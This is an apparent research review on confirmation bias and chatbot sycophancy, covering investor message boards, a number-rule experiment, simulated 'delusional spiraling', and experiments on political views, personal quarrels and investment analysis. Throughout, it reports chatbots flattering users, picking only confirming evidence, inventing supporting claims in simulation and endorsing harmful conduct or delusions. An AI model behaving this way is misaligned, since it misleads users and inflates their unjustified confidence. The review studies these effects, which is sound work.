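Outside the laboratory, people pick their own advisors. Michelle Chen, Bin Gu and Prabhudev Konana studied 72,019 interactions on 29 Yahoo Finance message boards and found that investors sought out people who shared their opinions (University of Texas at Austin, *Financial message boards birds of the same feather flock together*, 2008).

In *Information Valuation and Confirmation Bias in Virtual Communities*, Park, Konana and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with 502 investors on a large South Korean message board service, which CXO Advisory's *Seeking Confirming Opinions Rather Than Information?* identifies as Naver. They measured confirmation bias by how far investors favoured messages that supported what they already believed about a stock. The bias was stronger among investors who thought they knew more about the market and those who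 held stronger views of the stock. Investors with the bias were more overconfident, traded more actively and expected higher returns than were warranted.

*Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2023) used far more data, from about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users can label a post bullish if they expect the price to rise, or bearish if they expect it to fall. The researchers recorded whom each user started following after such a post, and whether that person was bullish or bearish about the same stock. They compared bulls and bears on the same stock and the same day, so news about the company could not explain the difference in whom they followed.

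Users who were bullish on a stock (bulls) were five times as likely as those who were bearish (bears) to follow another bull. Over the next 50 days, a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Bears also sought out other bears, so wishful thinking, which might explain the bulls' choices, does not seem to explain the whole pattern. Professionals sought out agreement less than others did, but still to a significant degree. The tendency was two to three times as strong among users who said they had just traded the stock, so having money at stake did not eliminate it.

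Cookson and colleagues also found that users' predictions were wrong on average. Over five trading days, a stock's return relative to the market was 1.9 percentage points lower after a bullish post than after a bearish one. Users who had seen only one side during the previous month did worse, with a shortfall of 2.3 points, but the shortfall was still about 1.4 points for those who had seen an even split. Allowing for users' stated experience barely changed this.

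Trading in a stock was heavier on days when opinions about it were more divided between users' feeds. Suppose two bullish and two bearish messages appear about a stock. If everyone sees all four, each feed contains a mix of opinions. If half the readers see only the bullish messages and half see only the bearish ones, each feed is one-sided and opinions are divided between feeds. The researchers measured trading in the market as a whole, so they could not tell whether the users with one-sided feeds were the ones buying and selling. The returns also describe stated opinions rather than anyone's profits, because StockTwits is not a trading platform, as the University of Colorado Boulder points out in its account of the study. Nor did the researchers measure confidence as a probability that they could compare with accuracy.

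### Selection and influence

These patterns could arise because agreement makes investors more confident (influence) or because investors who are already confident look for agreement (selection). The message boards provide good evidence of selection. On StockTwits, the more bullish posts a user had made about a stock that day, the more likely she was to follow other bulls afterward. Park and colleagues found that people with stronger prior views were more biased, which also suggests selection.

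The evidence of influence is weaker. Bulls who followed more bulls than bears over the next ten days repeated their bullish view on nearly twice as many of the following twenty days as other bulls. Cookson and colleagues say this could mean either that echo chambers strengthen beliefs or that people with more conviction build echo chambers. The lower returns are equally hard to interpret. The researchers compared posts by the same user about the same stock at different times, so the result can't be explained by some people always being worse at picking stocks. But someone who becomes too enthusiastic about a stock for a few weeks might follow more bulls and also judge the stock badly, even if the bulls have no effect on her.

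The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose which opinions people saw. Selection by the participants therefore cannot explain their extra confidence in Yaniv and colleagues' experiment. But they were guessing calories, and the experiment did not test whether they would risk more money. No study described here measures every step from another person's agreement to unjustified confidence, a bigger bet and a loss.

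Selection would also complicate any comparison between people who consult chatbots and people who don't. An investor may open a chatbot because she has already made up her mind and wants support, or reword her question until she gets it.

### A chatbot's agreement compared with a fellow investor's

In some respects, a chatbot's agreement could be better evidence than agreement from someone on a message board. The chatbot owns no shares, while the person posting may hope to push up the price. It can also draw on far more material than most amateur investors have read. And a user can ask for its view without revealing her own, which removes the most direct way for her opinion to shape the answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who could not form their own opinion first made better use of others' opinions but felt less confident than people who could. A user who asks a chatbot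 before making up her mind might therefore get more from its answer and feel less sure of the result.

If an investor states her view first, a chatbot's agreement may be weaker evidence that she is right than agreement from a stranger on a message board. The stranger usually formed his opinion before meeting her, even if she then chose to follow him because of it, whereas the chatbot composes its answer after reading hers. Several chatbot conversations also don't amount to several independent opinions, because the same model is likely to make the same mistakes each time. If the model was trained on the articles and forum posts that shaped her view, it may repeat her mistakes as well.

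Message boards also expose people to some disagreement, even when they try to avoid it. About 80% of labelled posts on StockTwits were bullish, and by the researchers' count, even bears' feeds were about 65% bullish. Users cannot delete old posts, so anyone can check whether a confident bull was right last time. In a private conversation with a chatbot, a user sees no case against her plan unless she asks for one, and she has no public record of how the chatbot's earlier endorsements turned out.

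## A rule-guessing experiment with an agreeing chatbot

A chatbot can strengthen a user's belief by showing only examples that fit the belief, without saying that it is right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. Because the puzzle has a known answer, they could check people's guesses immediately, which is rarely possible with a career plan or a stock pick.

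### Wason's number puzzle

The puzzle comes from the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 paper *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the numbers increase. Six students got it right the first time, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common mistake was to think the numbers had to go up by two. In later studies, about 20% of people solved the puzzle at the first attempt, according to *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*.

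A student who suspects that the numbers go up by two will tend to try sets such as 8-10-12 and 20-22-24. Both follow the rule, so she becomes surer. But any set that goes up by two also increases, so she would have heard "yes" whether her rule or Wason's was right. She can discover her mistake only by trying a set that breaks her own rule, such as 2-4-7. Students who got the answer right the first time tried eight sets on average before announcing it, and more of those sets conflicted with their ideas than fitted them. Those who got it wrong tried fewer than four on average, most of which fitted their ideas.

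In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that testing examples you expect to fit is often sensible. This strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because every set that fits the student's guess also fits the true rule. If the true rule were "three even numbers", she could try 1-3-5, hear "no", and learn that going up by two is not enough.

Batista and Griffiths used "three even numbers" as their rule, but their participants could not learn this way because the chatbot supplied the examples. It was supposed to show only sets that followed the rule, so its choice of sets determined whether participants saw anything that contradicted their guesses.

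### How a rational person can be misled

In Batista and Griffiths' model, a user tells the chatbot her current guess, receives an example and updates her beliefs using Bayes' theorem. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and draws its examples from the true rule, so she will find that rule after enough examples if it is among those she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from her guess. If she believes they come from the true rule, each one makes her more confident in the guess, even though the chatbot would show her the same kind of example if the guess were wrong.

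Suppose the game uses only sets of three different even numbers from 2 to 12, in increasing order. There are 20 possible sets, and four of them go up by two: 2-4-6, 4-6-8, 6-8-10 and 8-10-12. After seeing 2-4-6, the user thinks two rules are equally likely, a narrow one that allows only those four sets and a broad one, the true rule, that allows all 20. If the examples were random, each of the four sets would have a 1 in 4 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one, so she multiplies her odds on the narrow rule by five each time she sees one of them.

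She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her 4-6-8, 6-8-10 and 8-10-12. Her confidence rises from 50% to 83%, then 96%, then 99%. An impartial chatbot would have had an 80% chance of refuting her guess with the first example, and less than a 1% chance of producing three in a row that fitted it. If she knew that the chatbot picked examples to match her guess, she would realise that they were no evidence for it and stay at 50%, as with the advisor who always echoes the user.

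Batista and Griffiths also proved that a whole population of such users gets no closer to the truth on average, provided people choose their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is. In the example, half the users would guess the narrow rule and half the broad one. After one reply, everyone who guessed the narrow rule is 83% confident in it. Those who guessed the broad rule see a set drawn from all 20. A fifth of them happen to see one that goes up by two and also become 83% confident in the narrow rule, while the rest rule it out. Average belief in the narrow rule is then

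0.5 × 83% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 83% = 50%

which is where it started. With an impartial chatbot, it would have fallen to 17%. Sycophancy leaves the average unchanged while making most individuals much more certain, some of the right rule and some of the wrong one.

### What the participants learned

The experiment had 557 online participants, who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them two more sets of numbers, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. The table shows four of the five groups.

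| Examples the chatbot was to show | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on which sets to choose (unmodified GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Sets that conflict with the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The fifth group used a chatbot instructed to validate participants enthusiastically but not told which sets to show. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so flattery alone did not lower the discovery rate below that of the unmodified chatbot.

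Batista and Griffiths registered their predictions in advance, and all those about confidence held. Confirming examples raised confidence compared with conflicting ones, even among people who never found the rule (a rise of 10.5 points versus a fall of 15.8). The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence, both from its starting level and compared with conflicting examples, by about as much as the deliberately confirming chatbot did.

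The predictions about discovery had less support. Discovery rates differed across the five groups, as expected, but the results did not support the prediction that fewer people would find the rule with confirming examples than with conflicting ones. The difference of 5.7 points could easily have been due to chance. People using the unmodified chatbot found the rule significantly less often than those given conflicting examples, but the result was barely significant, and only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The researchers also predicted that confirming examples would lead to similar or lower discovery than the unmodified chatbot, and they found no significant difference. The two rates counted as equivalent in a follow-up test, but its margin allowed differences of up to 11.9 points, which is more than either rate. The comparison that showed a large gap between the unmodified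 chatbot and random examples was exploratory.

Random examples may have worked better than deliberately conflicting ones because an example that rules out one guess can still fit similar guesses. For instance, 2-8-14 rules out "numbers that go up by two" but still fits "equal steps" and "increasing". So a chatbot instructed to disagree may not be a good substitute for an independent source.

### How much of the overconfidence came from the chatbot

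The changes in confidence also put limits on how confident people were. Ratings could not go below zero, so the random group must have started at an average of at least 57%. If the unmodified group started at about the same level, it finished above 60%, although only 6% of its members were right, a calibration gap of more than 50 points. Most of that gap existed before the chatbot had shown anyone a new example, because the 2-4-6 task misleads people even without a chatbot. The random group finished at 43% or less, with 30% right, so it was much better calibrated.

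The unmodified chatbot therefore mostly preserved people's existing overconfidence. It raised their confidence by about 5 points from where they started and left them 62 points more confident than random examples did. No group did the task without a chatbot, and people may have grown slightly surer just by restating their guesses, as Heath and Gonzalez's work on explaining oneself would suggest.

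Some participants left after making their final guess but before rating their confidence in it, which adds some uncertainty to the results. The share without a final rating ranged from 1.8% in the confirming group to 16.1% in the random group. If those who left differed from those who stayed, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The missing ratings can't explain the largest difference, because the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points even if everyone missing from it had kept their original confidence. The unmodified group's rise of 5.4 points is less certain, because it could have been noticeably smaller if a few of the missing people had lost confidence.

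It is also unclear whether the unmodified chatbot chose confirming examples because of sycophancy. A person asked to follow 2-4-6 with another set might well say 8-10-12 without hearing anyone's guess, and a language model may do the same because it learned to produce likely continuations. Batista and Griffiths list training on human ratings and a tendency to stay consistent with what the user has said as possible causes. The effect on the user is the same whatever the cause, but making chatbots less flattering might not remove it.

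The experiment shows that selective examples can sustain unjustified confidence. It doesn't show that people would act on that confidence, because the participants had nothing at stake and spent about five minutes on the task.

### When the conversation goes on

Batista and Griffiths' participants saw only two new examples. Chandra and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations to see whether sycophancy could make someone nearly certain of something false, which they call delusional spiraling. One case that prompted their work was that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe.

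The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each of two competing claims, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability *s*, it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the claim she voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately. The user doesn't know about the sycophancy, so she treats every reply as honest evidence. The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she ever became 99% confident in the false claim.

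Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more replies for the false claim than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1%. With a sycophantic one, the replies depend on what she already believes. If *b* is her belief in the false claim, the probability that the next reply supports it is

sb + 0.4(1 − s)

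If the chatbot is sycophantic 80% of the time, the probability that a reply favours the false claim is 48% when the user is undecided, 80% when she is 90% sure of the false claim and 16% when she is 90% sure of the true one. A few misleading replies early on can move her toward the false claim, and later replies will then tend to push her further. If the chatbot is sycophantic less than about 17% of the time, replies favour the truth on average whatever she believes, so a spiral requires a longer run of misleading replies.

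Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Half of users spiralled when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level. False information therefore caused only part of the problem, and feedback between the user's opinions and the replies caused the rest.

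Some accounts exaggerate the findings. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed". In the simulation, even a chatbot that always panders leaves half of users believing the truth, because it supports whichever claim they happen to favour first.

### Accurate replies and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. They first restricted the sycophantic chatbot to true statements, so that it could only choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. Spirals became less common but did not disappear. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two pieces supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece chosen at random. A real chatbot usually has far more evidence to choose from. With ten pieces of the same quality, at least one would support the false claim 99% of the time,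 so the restriction may have helped in the simulation largely because the chatbot had only two.

The other remedy, telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, made spirals much rarer. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely, then uses the chatbot's replies to infer both how sycophantic it is and which claim is true. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation and found that knowing about the sycophancy cut the rate from about 45% to almost zero when the chatbot was highly sycophantic. But Chandra and colleagues found that spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Sycophancy at these levels is harder to notice, and the user still partly trusts a chatbot that is often honest.

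Even with the remedies combined, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made things worse for informed users, probably because selective facts are harder to detect than made-up claims.

The finding that even ideal reasoners can spiral therefore covers two very different situations. The user who takes every reply as honest evidence reasons perfectly from a false assumption, and she can go wrong very often. The informed user's assumptions are correct, so Bayes' rule keeps her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim to about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chance can still mislead her, but she isn't systematically overconfident. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase in risk could affect many people when a chatbot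 has a billion users.

Real people may not reason like the informed user. Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but his beliefs kept escalating.

### Why the simulation cannot say how common spirals are

Chandra and colleagues report that a simulated user who starts out leaning toward the truth spirals less often, although sycophancy still increases the risk. They chose the strength of the evidence, the length of the conversation and the user's starting belief arbitrarily, though they aimed for plausible values, so their percentages describe only the simulated conversations. Konigsberg similarly says his model shows a mechanism but does not measure its size in human populations.

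Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, real people should be at least as vulnerable. But someone who stubbornly ignores most of what a chatbot says is less rational than their simulated user and harder to mislead. Real users can also stop using the chatbot or ask someone else. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) notes that earlier models of these spirals leave out every outside influence on the user.

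Other simplifications could make the simulation too optimistic. It keeps the level of sycophancy fixed. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a later model by Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction and spirals develop faster. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested several recent chatbots on simulated users with delusions. When prompted to be honest, the chatbots pushed back but returned to affirming the delusions within a few turns. The tests were small, and most used a single model.

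There is some evidence from real conversations that users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model with mutual influence fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. But the researchers studied these people because their conversations had gone wrong, so the logs can't be used to estimate how many users spiral. The same limit applies to the nearly 300 cases that the Human Line Project, which documents such incidents, had collected by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. In ordinary decisions the overall effect may even be positive, since *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot improved people's accuracy on average.

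## Chatbots told to validate or challenge people's opinions and conduct

Two research teams have run large experiments on questions with no definite answer, one on political opinions and the other on personal quarrels. Both teams instructed one chatbot to side with the user and another to push back. These topics are closer to everyday chatbot use than finding the rule in a number puzzle, but without a correct answer it is harder to tell when someone has become too confident.

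### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants rated how much they agreed with a political position and how certain they were, talked briefly with a chatbot, and then repeated both ratings. An opinion counts as more extreme the further it is from the middle of the scale.

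In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate their views on gun control, and another's was told to question those views and open people up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

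According to Iyer, the chatbot told to validate people made their opinions 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points, while the one told to challenge them made opinions 2.3 points less extreme. The researchers had expected GPT-4o without either instruction to make opinions more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. This result is closest to ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot to validate them.

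Heath and Gonzalez found that putting a view into words can make people surer of it. The control group never had to explain their views on gun control. The people who talked to the unprompted chatbot did, but their opinions did not become significantly more extreme, so explaining a view probably accounts for little of the validating chatbot's effect on extremity.

The second experiment repeated the first with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the unprompted chatbot and split the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only agreed or disagreed. Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them, and challenging chatbots made them less so.

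Facts affected people's opinions more than praise did. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to a validating one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a challenging one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Some of the difference may have arisen because the challenging chatbot's facts moderated people's views. Still, the result fits Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, where enthusiastic praise alone did not make people less likely to find the rule. Removing a chatbot's flattery without changing how it selects facts might therefore make very little difference.

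Validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves as further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the attitude ratings are. A few minutes of talking about abortion doesn't make people more intelligent, so the higher ratings had no basis, although they would be errors only for people who had not underrated themselves before. Overplacement, or overrating oneself relative to others, is also the kind of overconfidence that went with heavier trading in Glaser and Weber's data. But those investors rated their investing skill, and it is unclear whether agreement about politics would make people rate that skill more highly.

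### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by comparing 11 models with people. They tested the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

Their summary says the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misread it as meaning that a chatbot is 1.49 times as likely as a person to agree. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisors endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, according to the counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, and averaged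 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49% combines these requests with a set of Reddit posts, as Stanford (2026) explains, and the gap on those posts was 51 points.

These rates leave out most replies because the researchers counted only those that clearly endorsed the user's action or clearly did not. Their annotators could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. The rule excluded 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 69% of the human replies. When all replies are counted, the models clearly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people 12%. The models still endorsed it about twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. The difference was larger for replies that clearly did not endorse the action, which made up 19% of people's replies and about 3% of the models'. Because these chatbots rarely objected, a user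 learns little when one doesn't object.

The Reddit posts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. How well their agreement distinguishes bad behavior from acceptable behavior also depends on how often they side with posters the forum had cleared. The models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, again counting only clear replies.

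### Quarrels, imagined and real

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man had told relatives at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. The forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies had supported them. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version that took the forum's view.

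In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was told to treat their conduct as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified, and to stay polite either way.

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the quarrel, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who received agreement than among those who received criticism.

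| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Even there, people rated how right they felt at about 5.2 on average after agreement and 4.2 after criticism.

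Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its supposed author made a significant difference to either rating. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more and thought it better, but agreement influenced them no more than it influenced those who believed an AI had written it. A stranger's endorsement would apparently have had as much effect as a chatbot's, so the main difference may be that chatbots endorse people more freely. Agreement had more effect on participants who saw the advisor as objective.

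### Whether people notice agreement and prefer it

Many people do not seem to recognise agreement as bias. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people considered validating chatbots unbiased and challenging ones highly biased, and they preferred the validating ones and chose to talk to them. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written comments for words such as "fair" and "unbiased". About 7% of people the AI had agreed with described it this way, compared with 8% of those it had criticised, and the difference was not significant. A user who doesn't see the bias can't correct for it, so she is more like the uninformed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation than the informed one.

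People who received agreement also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. But these comparisons were between strong agreement and strong criticism, so they can't show whether people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version could raise concerns, but only gently, and the hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even if that made its answers less accurate.

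The researchers first measured how often each version still gave a correct answer after a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which the opinion was stronger | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
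|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Baseline | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 9% | 26% | 10% |

The objective version agreed with people less than the baseline did. People rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the baseline. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust.

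Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for users of the soft-sycophantic one. An AI grader rated the final emails about equally good in every group.

These results don't show that users noticed a loss of accuracy and accepted it. The proposals had no correct answer, and all four versions scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test that involved no pressure. Large differences in accuracy appeared only when the simulated user kept pushing, so the participants may never have seen a factual error. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't say whether people would prefer a less accurate chatbot. They also can't say whether people objected to the objective version's disagreement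 or to its tone.

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Some of the rise may have come simply from discussing the subject, but the study had no control condition without AI to test this. Confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the baseline, but the differences across all four versions were just short of significance after correction for the number of tests.

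This does not contradict Rathje and colleagues. Their 4-point rise in certainty would be about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which an experiment with roughly 50 people per version could easily miss.

### Agreement compared with criticism

In the quarrel experiments, agreement may have made people feel more justified, or criticism may have made them feel less so. Cheng and colleagues can't separate the two effects because every participant received either agreement or criticism. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction matters a great deal, because the extremity of people's opinions differed by about 5 points between their validating and challenging chatbots, and nearly half of that difference came from the challenging one.

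In another experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views changed their opinions more than one that reinforced them, but people trusted it less. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot were also more likely to shift their position in later discussions with other people.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit agreement. To check whether their agreeing chatbot was realistic, they had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write replies at each point in the same conversations. Both models' replies endorsed the user at rates much closer to the agreeing chatbot's than to the critical one's, so the agreeing chatbot reasonably represents the commercial products of 2025. But the critical chatbot is a poor substitute for a no-AI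 control, because someone who talks to nobody doesn't usually hear that her behaviour was unjustified. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* included a no-AI control, and there AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average.

### Feeling right without a right answer

The attitude ratings show that people became more certain, but not whether they became overconfident, because an opinion on gun control can't be scored for accuracy. Someone who becomes more certain after hearing several facts that support her view may be reacting reasonably, even if the chatbot left out the facts on the other side.

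The imagined quarrels come closer to having a right answer because the forum's verdict provides a benchmark, and agreement moved people away from that verdict. A Reddit forum may have unusual standards, but Cheng and colleagues report that their comparison of models with people held up when they used paid online workers' judgments instead. The experiments do not show how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers chose four cases in which GPT-4o had contradicted the forum.

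The experiment had no verdict to check people's views of their own quarrels against. The researchers looked for disputes in which either side might have a point, such as one over leaving a sibling out of a small party. The critical chatbot blamed every participant, so some who felt less justified after talking to it may have been right all along, in which case the criticism made their judgment worse. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change how justified people feel, but not which group ended up closer to the truth.

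### From intentions to actions

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they meant to repair a quarrel but did not measure whether they went on to do so. As a step toward measuring behaviour, they analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Among people who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing an apology takes more commitment than choosing a number on a scale but is much easier than facing the other person.

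A single conversation also can't show the effects of consulting a chatbot for weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The sycophantic AI gave users immediate emotional support, but it also changed how they approached their closest relationships. The title describes a change in how dealing with other people feels, which is not a measure of what users did.

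The experiments on quarrels would be weak evidence about risk-taking even if people acted as they intended. Agreement made participants less willing to act, because people who feel they are in the right have less reason to apologise. But confidence in a plan to buy shares gives someone more reason to act. Refusing to apologise can also end a friendship, but participants in these experiments did not have to risk anything on being right.

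## Investment judgments made with a chatbot

In two investing studies, people became more confident after using a chatbot, but the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with the users. A chatbot may therefore raise confidence in ways other than by agreeing, and a study of agreement would have to rule these out.

*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 people who invest their own money. Nearly half had used generative AI to help them understand financial information or make investment decisions, and 28% did so at least once a week.

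### The same answers, with and without a conversation

In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) tested whether the back-and-forth of a chat changes how people rate their own ability. The figures here come from Croom's dissertation, and the experiments also appeared in the Journal of Accounting Research.

In the first experiment, 264 accounting students read the earnings announcements of two fictional sportswear companies. They had five minutes per company to answer five questions, such as how its sales channels were trending and what this suggested about its future. One group used an interactive version of "FinGPT", an assistant that Croom built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, typing questions and watching the replies appear word by word. A second group used a static version, with the five questions and their answers already on the page. A third group had only the documents and a keyword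 search.

Croom wanted both versions to give the same information, so the model received a list of facts to include in each answer and instructions to steer students back to the five questions if they asked about anything else. A student who typed only half of a question still got the full answer. Students felt they had more control over the interactive version's replies, rating their control 6.8 out of 11, compared with 4.8 for the static version.

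Afterwards, the students imagined reading another company's annual report without help. They rated how well they could answer questions about its background, figures and performance. They also took a quiz on the two companies they had studied.

| Group | Students | Self-rated ability (1 to 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive FinGPT | 76 | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| Static FinGPT | 103 | 6.22 | 6.65 |
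| No FinGPT | 85 | 6.11 | 4.62 |

Students with the static version learned much more than those without FinGPT but rated themselves hardly any higher. Students with the interactive version rated themselves highest, although they learned less than the static group. According to Croom's summary, interactivity hindered people's processing of the information, but this is true only compared with reading the same answers on a page. The interactive group still scored 1.4 points higher on the quiz than students without FinGPT.

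Croom suggests that people who can easily ask again pay more attention to how they got an answer than to the answer itself. Typing questions also took up some of the five minutes, but lack of time probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The shortfall remained when Croom allowed for how many questions each student had answered, and it was largest for the questions that students would have reached first.

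These results don't give a calibration gap, because nobody went on to analyse another company's report without help. The case for overconfidence depends on random assignment, which should have made the groups about equally able to begin with. Students who used the interactive version showed no sign on the quiz of having learned more than those who used the static one. Their extra confidence therefore seems to have had no basis, but if they had underrated themselves before, it may have made their view of their ability more accurate. Croom also didn't ask students to compare themselves with other people, so the experiment didn't measure overplacement.

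### Crediting oneself with the tool's ability

Croom's explanation is that people who direct a tool feel in control of what it produces, lose track of where their own contribution ends, and credit themselves with some of the tool's ability. Psychologists had already proposed a similar explanation for web searches. As Croom recounts, Fisher and colleagues (2015) found that people who looked up answers online overrated their ability to answer other questions without the internet. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) objected that searching differs from not searching in other ways, including the time and effort it takes.

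Croom's second experiment tested whether the effect came only from typing questions. All 120 students typed their own, but some used a less interactive version of FinGPT that took 30 seconds to reply, showed one reply at a time and mixed in answers to other questions. Students rated their ability at 6.66 with the fully interactive version and 6.13 with the other. There was no group without FinGPT, so it is unclear whether the fully interactive version raised students' ratings or the other version lowered them. Students had only five minutes to finish, so waiting 30 seconds for each reply may well have discouraged them.

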